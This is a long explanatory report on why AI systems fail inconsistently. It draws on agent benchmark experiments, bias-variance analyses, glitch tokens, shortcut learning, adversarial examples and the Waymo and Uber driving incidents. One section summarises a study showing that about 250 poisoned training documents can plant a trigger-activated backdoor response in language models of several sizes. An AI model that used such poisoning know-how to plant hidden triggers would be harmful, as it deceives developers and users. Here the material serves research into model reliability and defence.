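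They compared conditions task by task with two statistical tests. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that switched between "solved on every run" and "not solved on every run". If b tasks switched to "solved on every run" and c tasks switched the other way, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which is large when the changes mostly go in one direction. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts smaller changes, such as a rise from one success in three runs to two. The table shows pass^3, the share of tasks solved on all three runs, and the net change b − c.

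| Change | Model | pass^3 before | pass^3 after | Net change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen | 0.222 | 0.166 | −20 |
| | OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | +20 |
| | UI-TARS | 0.152 | 0.205 | +19 |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.416 | −10 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 | −20 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 | −1 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.576 | +48 |
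| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.673 | +22 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.382 | +9 |

The net changes of −10, −1 and +9 were too small to distinguish from chance, but Kimi's number of successes per task rose significantly with clearer instructions.

Setting the temperature to zero and using batch-invariant computation removed the randomness, but results still differed between runs. Something else must have varied, perhaps when an agent took a screenshot or what a web page contained. Giving the agents a fixed plan to follow on every run brought Qwen's pass^3 back to 0.219, about where it had started, but cut UI-TARS's to 0.169.

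These results don't show whether GPT-5 would become more reliable without random sampling. The researchers tested this only on three smaller open models, and OpenAI's interface required a temperature of 1 for GPT-5.

The cosmetic test altered the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone. It combined one run on the normal desktop with one run on each of two altered desktops and compared the result with three normal runs. Claude's decline shows that at least one of these changes affected it, but not which one. Changing the time zone may also be more than cosmetic for a task that involves dates.

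Clearer instructions produced the largest gain in the table because some of the original instructions could reasonably be read in two ways. When asked to "make Times New Roman the default font", the GPT-5 agent changed the default for the open document, while the scoring program required a change for all future documents. When asked to add a "note" to a slide, Kimi inserted a comment instead of speaker's notes.

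But some of the gain came from matching instructions to faulty scoring, not from removing ambiguity. One task clearly asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the scoring program wrongly accepted only answers with exactly three. When the instruction was rewritten to ask for three, the agents went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. The researchers do not report how many of the 361 tasks had such errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from them.

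Agents could also retry up to five times after a failure. GPT-5's pass^3 rose to 0.557 when agents learned only that the attempt had failed, and to 0.632 when a simulated user explained what was wrong. Rewriting the instruction beforehand, with no retries, had given 0.576. Telling an agent what the user wants therefore helped about as much as allowing up to five retries with only a failure notice, although both the simulated user and the rewritten instructions drew on the scoring program.

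In a final experiment, the researchers started from the clearer instructions and gave agents plans based on their own earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424, while Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.662. The researchers conclude that differences between an agent's strategies are a key cause of unreliability. That may be right, but the plans also contained lessons about the tasks used to test the agents, and those lessons could have raised the success rate by themselves.

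The experiments show that sampling, appearance and wording can each change how often an agent succeeds. They can't show how much each factor contributed to the 42% of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved only sometimes in the ten-run test described earlier. To find that out, researchers would have to apply the changes to the same model both separately and together.

### Random and systematic error as reasoning lengthens

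Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how much of a model's error is random without trying to find the cause. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

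For a task that a system either passes or fails, the split follows from the success rate p. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). System A from the first section, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, has an error of 0.1. Variance accounts for 0.09 of that, so 90% of its error is random. System B, which always fails on the same tenth of tasks, has the same error but no variance. Hägele and colleagues apply this kind of split to the individual software tests in coding tasks and use a related formula for multiple-choice questions.

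The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The random share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The random share of errors was clearly higher in the long answers, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

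*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. If so, the result reflects the questions and not a weakness of the models. The critique accepts the correlation itself, which suggests that agents will fail less predictably on longer tasks. But the correlation doesn't justify recommending shorter reasoning, because when the researchers told models to reason for longer, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

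Hägele and colleagues' claim that larger and more capable models are often more incoherent is much weaker. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. One of the researchers replied in the comments that two of three settings showed a robust rise in incoherence. RobertM's objection is more convincing than the reply. One of those two settings was a survey in which people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence, and the other was a toy mathematical task. For the Qwen3 language models, the random share of error fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

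He also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model with almost no errors can score very high. The pass-or-fail arithmetic supports his point. On a single task, the random share equals p, so a system that fails one attempt in ten scores 90% and one that fails nine in ten scores 10%. The same researcher's side conceded that the term had caused confusion and revised the blog post that accompanied the paper.

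*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects on more practical grounds that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and fixes. A random draw of words and an ambiguous instruction would both show up as variance, but engineers would fix the first by changing the sampling and the second by asking the user to clarify.

Averaging several answers to the same question gives a more consistent result, whatever causes the answers to vary. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. They point out that an agent can rarely do the same with actions, because it usually can't undo one and try again. Averaging also left the bias unchanged, so a model that tends towards a wrong answer still does so after 32 attempts.

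## Why does a system fail on particular inputs and handle similar ones correctly?

If a robot stops for everybody except people carrying large boxes, averaging or retrying won't help, and engineers have to find out what it does differently when a person has a box. In a hand-written program, the cause may be in a few lines of code. But a trained model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, so researchers have to find the cause by experiment.

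### Conditions that have to coincide

Even hand-written code can work on one input and fail on a nearly identical one. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that runs one block of code when the pressure is below 10. That block contains a faulty section that runs only when the volume is above 300. At a pressure of 9, the program works with a volume of 300 but fails with 301. At a pressure of 10, it works with any volume.

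Faults that appear only when several conditions coincide can stay hidden for a long time. If each condition holds for one input in 100, independently of the others, two hold together for one input in 10,000 and four for one in 100 million. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note that components often fail after months without trouble when use of the program suddenly increases, because new customers enter combinations of values that nobody has entered before.

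NIST and others used failure reports to count how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure to occur. Each column of the table shows the share of failures that needed at most the number of conditions in its heading.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
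| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Researchers planted the errors in the aircraft software, while those in the other five systems arose naturally. No failure depended on more than six conditions. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule, and testers use it to decide which combinations of conditions to try.

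LogiGear Magazine describes one of the rare failures that require four conditions, in a medical device. The conditions included a dose given on demand and the passing of exactly 31 days. By contrast, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) classifies the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a failure with a single condition. The rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of its predecessor, Ariane 4, and a numerical conversion in the software failed.

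The counts in the table are less reliable than they appear. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to tell which conditions had caused the failure. The other 233 may well include failures that needed more conditions, since those are harder to explain. Some of the high counts for the browser and the server may be too high, because the researchers assumed that a condition mattered when a report did not make this clear.

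The table doesn't settle whether failures are more complicated in products already on sale, as you would expect if testers had removed the simple ones. The medical devices and the network security software were both in use, yet a single condition was enough to cause 66% of the failures in the devices and 17% in the software.

The numbers may be low partly because programmers rarely write complicated conditions. In the software of five airborne systems, 74% of the 7,685 branching statements depended on one variable and 94% on no more than two. But in most of the systems in the table, failures needed more than two conditions, so simple branches can explain only part of the pattern.

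Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that testing combinations of values may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, such as a robot's. There is even less reason to expect the rule to hold for a neural network that processes pictures, because its output can depend on every pixel at once and its code has no branches written for individual pixels.

### Gaps in the training data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a collection of examples. Suppose a robot's detector learns from a million pictures, of which 20 show a person behind a large box. A detector that gets all 20 wrong loses only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy, so correcting them would barely reduce the average error. The usual test probably won't reveal the problem either. If testers set aside 10,000 pictures from the same source, there is an 82% chance that none of them shows a person behind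 a box.

Language models offer a clear example because researchers can test every token in a model's vocabulary. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts when the token occurs in the text. If a token rarely occurs, its embedding stays close to its arbitrary starting values. People call these glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or unrelated output.

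*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that developers typically build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and from a smaller dataset. A string can therefore be common enough in that dataset to get its own token but almost absent from the model's training text. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found evidence of this in StarCoder2, a model for writing programs. Variable names and parts of them made up 44% of its under-trained tokens, which the paper links to tokenizers that fit too closely to a few large software projects.

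*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing a single space changed a model's answer. When asked about "fort awesome", the model described a library of icons. When asked about "fortawesome", a single token in its vocabulary, it described a game about building forts. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

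To see how common the problem is, one study tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks for 14.9% of tokens. Counting any failure is a broad criterion, and it almost certainly includes tokens that appeared often in training, since language models also miscount the letters of ordinary words.

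The repairs are better evidence about the cause. Tang and colleagues left the models and the text unchanged but replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spelled the same string. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average. If a model fails on a string as one token but succeeds when the string is split into several, it must have been able to do the task, so the weakness lay in how it represented the string. Some of the repairs may have a simpler explanation, because splitting a token also makes its letters easier to count and spell.

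Input-specific failures are hard to remove without causing new ones, as an earlier attempt in the same research shows. Tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones, so the researchers deleted the merging rules that produced the glitch tokens. For one Llama model, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, and the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. In the Qwen model they tested the same way, "rastructure" was a glitch token, but the tokenizer also used it to build "Infrastructure". With the rule for "rastructure" deleted, "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces, and the model failed on a word it had previously handled correctly.

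### How few examples can plant a response

An input-specific failure may be deliberate. Anyone who can add text to a model's training data may be able to plant a response that the model gives only when a chosen trigger appears, while it behaves normally on other inputs. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find this failure because testers don't know which trigger to include.

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mixed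 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training text. The planted response to the trigger was harmless gibberish.

A hundred documents were not enough to plant the response reliably in any model, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

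Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies found harder to plant. Later stages of training might also weaken a planted response.

The result also bears on accidental gaps. If the number of examples matters more than their share, developers may not need to make people with boxes a large part of a million pictures. A few hundred might be enough, but a detector would probably need many more, because people with boxes differ in size, clothing, posture and lighting, whereas a trigger is the same every time.

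### Cues that usually accompany the right answer

A system can also fail on inputs that its training data covered reasonably well, if it has learned to rely on a cue that usually goes with the right answer but isn't what makes the answer right. This is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many apparently separate problems of deep learning are symptoms of it, and adds that psychologists and teachers know similar behaviour in animals and pupils.

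Suppose head and shoulders are visible in 99% of the training pictures that show a person. A detector that looks only for head and shoulders finds 99% of the people. To find the rest, it would have to learn a harder pattern, such as a pair of legs under a box, for a gain of only one percentage point. Training may well stop before the detector learns that pattern.

In image recognition, the misleading cue is often the background or the texture. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises earlier findings that networks gave different predictions for the same object in different surroundings. It also explains that collecting more data may not help if all the pictures come from similar places, because the new ones contain the same cue.

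A shortcut should cause false alarms as well as missed responses. A robot that relies on head and shoulders to detect people would miss a person behind a box, but it would also stop for a poster of a face. A robot that misses the person only because it has never seen boxes would have no particular reason to stop for the poster. Testers can therefore distinguish the two causes by showing the robot the cue alone, as well as a person whose cue is hidden.

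Language models can fail on a simple question because its wording resembles a well-known problem. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave models simple counting questions phrased like famous puzzles, such as the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. The models' written reasoning typically began by noting the resemblance, and the models tended to misjudge how complicated the question was. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the mistakes. Relying on the resemblance would give correct answers to most questions that sound like the birthday paradox, because the standard solution is right for them.

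A model can also answer a question correctly because the wording is familiar. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Its results suggest that models sometimes succeed because they recognise phrases from their training data, not only because they analyse the problem. Such a model could pass a test that uses the textbook version of a problem and fail when a customer describes the same situation in other words. The model receives the two versions as different sequences of tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to treat them alike.

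### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant information to a problem can do as much damage as changing its wording. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer, and made a second version of each with an irrelevant passage. The passage was typically about 37 words long, in a problem of about 226. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times at temperature zero, with and without a request to explain the answer.

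The passage reduced average accuracy from 59% to 46%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, by as much as 27 percentage points, and the remaining model, Claude Sonnet 4, hardly changed.

| Type of model | Number | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
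| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

The differences between the three falls are too small to distinguish from chance. Models that reason were more accurate overall, but Akimitsu found no sign that reasoning reduced the passage's effect on them. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not narrow the gap.

Across all models, agreement among a model's answers on its five runs was about 0.87 with or without the passage, on Akimitsu's scale, where 1 means that the answer never changed. If the passage had mainly made answers vary more between runs, agreement should have dropped along with accuracy. It seems instead to have turned many right answers into wrong ones that recur, as happens in an input-specific failure.

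Akimitsu goes further and claims that models with no reasoning mode repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models vary their answers. The evidence for this is weak. The passage raised agreement by about 0.017 in models with no reasoning mode and lowered it by 0.015 in those that reason by default. The agreement score also counts repeated right answers, and the first group had only five models.

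A person who checks such answers may not notice anything wrong, because the reasoning is coherent but starts from a wrong premise. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% of responses without the passage and 85% with it.

The passage also lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated as easy, with a drop of 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on those problems could not fall. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model solved less than half the time, the link between rated difficulty and lost accuracy was about half as strong.

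These results come from one field, and a single author wrote the problems, but other studies found similar effects. Akimitsu cites research from 2024 in which one irrelevant clause reduced accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 65%. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) varied the amount of irrelevant material in mathematical word problems. On problems of a fixed depth, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the reasoning steps right with one irrelevant item and 19% with 15. Accuracy fell faster on problems that needed more steps.

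Longer reasoning can make the problem worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes models that focused on irrelevant details, considered a simpler answer and then returned to the details. The dice study, however, found that models with explicit reasoning generally did better on misleading problems. Both findings can hold if reasoning helps a model reject a quick but wrong answer and also gives it more chances to use information it should ignore. Most exam questions contain only the facts needed to solve them, so using every fact in a question may itself be a shortcut that models have learned.

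### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, although the change shouldn't affect the answer. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributed these errors to small changes adding up. A model that sums thousands of input values can be very sensitive to a tiny change in all of them, even if no single value has much influence.

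Take a detector that gives each pixel of a 100 by 100 picture a weight, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds up the results. If the score is above zero, the robot stops. In symbols, with w for the weights, x for the picture and η for the change:

new score = w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Someone shifts each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each pixel lowers it by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and together they lower it by 10. A picture that scored 5, well within the range for stopping, now scores −5, and the robot drives on. The same shift in a picture of 100 pixels would lower the score by only 0.1.

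The direction of the shifts matters. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.1, a hundredth as much as when the directions are chosen to push the score the same way. This is why a detector can handle ordinary camera noise and still fail on a fainter, carefully chosen change.

Accidental changes can fall between these extremes. A new lens or a different image-compression setting alters many pixels in a systematic way. If 55% of the shifts lower the score and 45% raise it, the score falls by 1, which is enough to change the response to a picture near the threshold. A robot might therefore start to miss a few particular pedestrians after a seemingly harmless camera upgrade.

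Real networks are not simple sums. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted, but later tests gave mixed results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that behave like a simple sum within small regions of possible inputs and change their behaviour at the borders. If the linear explanation were exactly right, an ordinary picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports experiments that support the linear explanation, but acknowledges that some linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples.

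The 2019 result shows that a network doesn't act as a single sum all the way from the original picture to the altered one. Small changes could still accumulate, because each layer adds up many weighted inputs before it does anything else.

### A flaw in the model or a real pattern in the data?

The arithmetic explains how tiny changes can add up, but not why training would produce weights that allow this. One view is that the weights reflect a flaw in the model, such as odd behavior on inputs unlike any in the training data. The other is that the model has learned a pattern that really does distinguish the categories but is so faint that a small change can reverse it. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features.

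The detector above can illustrate the second view. Suppose that when a person is present, each pixel is on average 0.005 away from its middle value in the direction of its weight, and when nobody is there, 0.005 away in the opposite direction. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides this difference in any single pixel. Over 10,000 pixels that vary independently, the average score is 5 with a person and −5 without one, with a standard deviation of 1, so the detector is wrong only about three times in ten million. The pattern is real and useful, but it is also fragile, because shifting each pixel against it by 0.01, a tenth of the random variation, reverses the detector's answers.

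The two views predict different things.

| | If the model has a flaw | If the pattern is real but fragile |
|---|---|---|
| A new model trained only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong answers they produce | Learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures | Can recognise ordinary pictures |
| More training data of the same kind | May remove the weakness | Leaves it in place, because the pattern still predicts the right answer |
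| Removing the weakness | Need not reduce ordinary accuracy | Costs some accuracy, because the model loses a useful pattern |

Researchers have tried the experiment in the first row. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* reports that you can train a classifier using only adversarial examples made with another classifier. This works even with pictures of random noise that the other classifier confidently assigns to a category.

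This could happen with the imaginary detector. Someone could alter a random half of a mixed set of pictures until the detector reports a person, alter the other half until it reports nobody, and label them accordingly. The labels would then have nothing to do with whether a picture actually shows a person, so a new model couldn't learn from the visible shape and could learn only from the faint pattern, which matches the labels. Because the same pattern is present in ordinary pictures, the new model would recognise people in those too.

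This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit only meaningless quirks. It isn't decisive, because the altered pictures were made using a classifier that had already learned the categories, and the new model may partly be copying what that classifier had learned. It also doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. A network could rely on fragile patterns for some inputs and have plain flaws that affect others. The "Fortawesome" failure looks more like a flaw, because a nearly untrained embedding carries little information.

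The real-pattern view explains the retraining experiment better, and it is compatible with the linear arithmetic, which describes how a small change reverses such a pattern. It is also less convenient for developers, because the imaginary detector has no defect to repair. To make the detector withstand the shift, they would have to stop it from using the pattern that makes it so accurate.

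## What have self-driving vehicles shown about inconsistent responses?

In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and then drove past them. A self-driving car should find such a bus easy to respond to, because it is large and brightly lit and the law fixes the response. In Texas, for example, drivers who approach one must stop and remain stopped.

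### Why Waymo's cars set off again

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that prompted it. On 22 September, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

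Waymo explained the behaviour in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a rule for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The old rule then applied, and the car moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

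Like the pressure-and-volume fault in NIST's guide, this failure came from a combination, in this case an old rule and new, wrong predictions. The rule had not caused this behaviour with earlier predictions, but it made the wrong ones more harmful. Engineers could easily have missed the problem if they tested each part separately, and miles driven with earlier software were weaker evidence about the new release.

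| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that contained the fault |
| Mid-September | The release is in wide use |
| 22 September | First failure that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| October | Engineers find the fault while analysing a rise in such events |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a school bus in Austin |
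| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of the fix |

All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault because they ran the same software, but the fault appeared only in certain encounters. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The recall report doesn't explain how those encounters differed from others, so it is unclear whether the failures were input-specific or intermittent.

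The cars had responded to the bus before they drove on, so better cameras would not have helped. A May 2026 recall concerned a similar gap between detection and action. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could slow down without stopping after it detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

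About two months after Waymo installed the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three passenger cars then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth passenger car drove past. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus with its stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

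The car's first response was correct, and would have stayed correct if the car had waited. Once a car has stopped for a bus, an assistant's "No" can save it a needless wait, for instance behind a parked bus, but if that answer is wrong, the car may pass a bus it should have waited for. Suppose cars ask for help in one encounter in ten, and assistants wrongly clear them to go in one of every 100 of those cases. The result is one failure in 1,000 encounters, even if the software never makes a mistake on its own. A fleet that met 3,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass three of them.

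Although this was a human error, it makes sense to judge the car and its remote assistants together, because the children at the bus stop face the same danger whoever made the mistake. NHTSA, the regulator, takes this approach in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions it sent to Waymo. It defines the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asks what criteria assistants use to let a car proceed.

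The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No". If the assistant had a poor view of the bus, assistants need better video, but if the assistant misread a clear picture, a second person may need to confirm the answer.

### Did the fix work?

The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about 19 school bus incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By mid-January, the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had also complained that five violations happened after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17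 November.

The district wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the company could show that the fix worked. This would have limited the cars to hours when they rarely met a school bus. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review, called a recall query, to assess whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a small blog whose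 author read the regulator's filing, adds that NHTSA has marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

This means that the fix didn't end the problem, but it doesn't show that the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the query began almost a year after the fix. Suppose the cars passed three buses a week before the fix and one a week afterwards. There would be 27 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 36 in the 36 school weeks after it. So 57% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though it cut the weekly rate by two thirds. Growth in the fleet would raise the later number further.

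Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Incidents could have continued without citations, but if they also stopped in March, Waymo's cars are behaving much better now and the November fix looks less effective. In the example, a majority would then mean at least 28 incidents in about 15 weeks, or nearly two a week, so the fix would have cut the rate by little more than a third, and later changes would account for most of the improvement.

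The fix may also have addressed only part of the problem. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, Waymo's engineers found the August fault while examining "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, so cars had probably passed some of these buses before the fault appeared. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes six incidents reported by Atlanta's public schools since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release. If so, repairing the August fault would have returned the cars to their earlier failure rate, and the January incident shows one way they could still fail.

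### Are the cars better than human drivers?

Waymo has defended its cars mainly by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. In January he told CBS News that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. He also said that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year.

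Peña may well be right. On 12 January, five passenger cars passed the same bus as the Waymo car. But these figures don't show whether human drivers do worse overall, because nobody has published how often they meet a stopped school bus. Suppose Waymo's cars fail in one encounter in 1,000. If Austin's drivers meet stopped buses a million times a year, 10,000 violations would mean they fail ten times as often as Waymo's cars. With 20 million encounters, they would fail half as often.

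Testing the claim would require Waymo to release the number of stopped school buses its cars have encountered and the number they passed illegally, including cases without a citation. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle. Figures for human drivers are harder to get. Cameras on Austin's school buses photograph vehicles that fail to stop, so they can record violations by Waymo cars and human drivers in the same way, but they don't count the drivers who stop. Somebody would need to watch complete video from a sample of bus stops and count the drivers who stop and those who don't, ideally on the streets and at the hours when Waymo's cars were driving.

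The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the illegal passes were safe. Even if one pass in 100 ended in a collision, there would be a 74% chance of no collisions in the 30 recorded incidents, 24 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo offers stronger evidence in its recall report, where it says that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working fully while the cars drove past. But a child can step out from in front of a bus at the last moment, which is why drivers have to wait. According to the school district's letter, one car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

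Peña also pointed out that Waymo's cars have one twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers. That figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and an average can hide a failure on one stimulus, as it did for system B.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Waymo's cars reacted to the buses before driving on, but in an earlier and much worse case, the software never identified what was in front of the car. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the car's records.

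The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in about 40 metres, even with the limits Uber had placed on automatic braking, but the software kept changing its label for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
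| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new object with no past movement.

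A steady label would not have been enough to save her. When the software labelled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a "pedestrian". The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met such people. The specification had left out an ordinary stimulus, as in the delivery-robot example of a person lying on the pavement.

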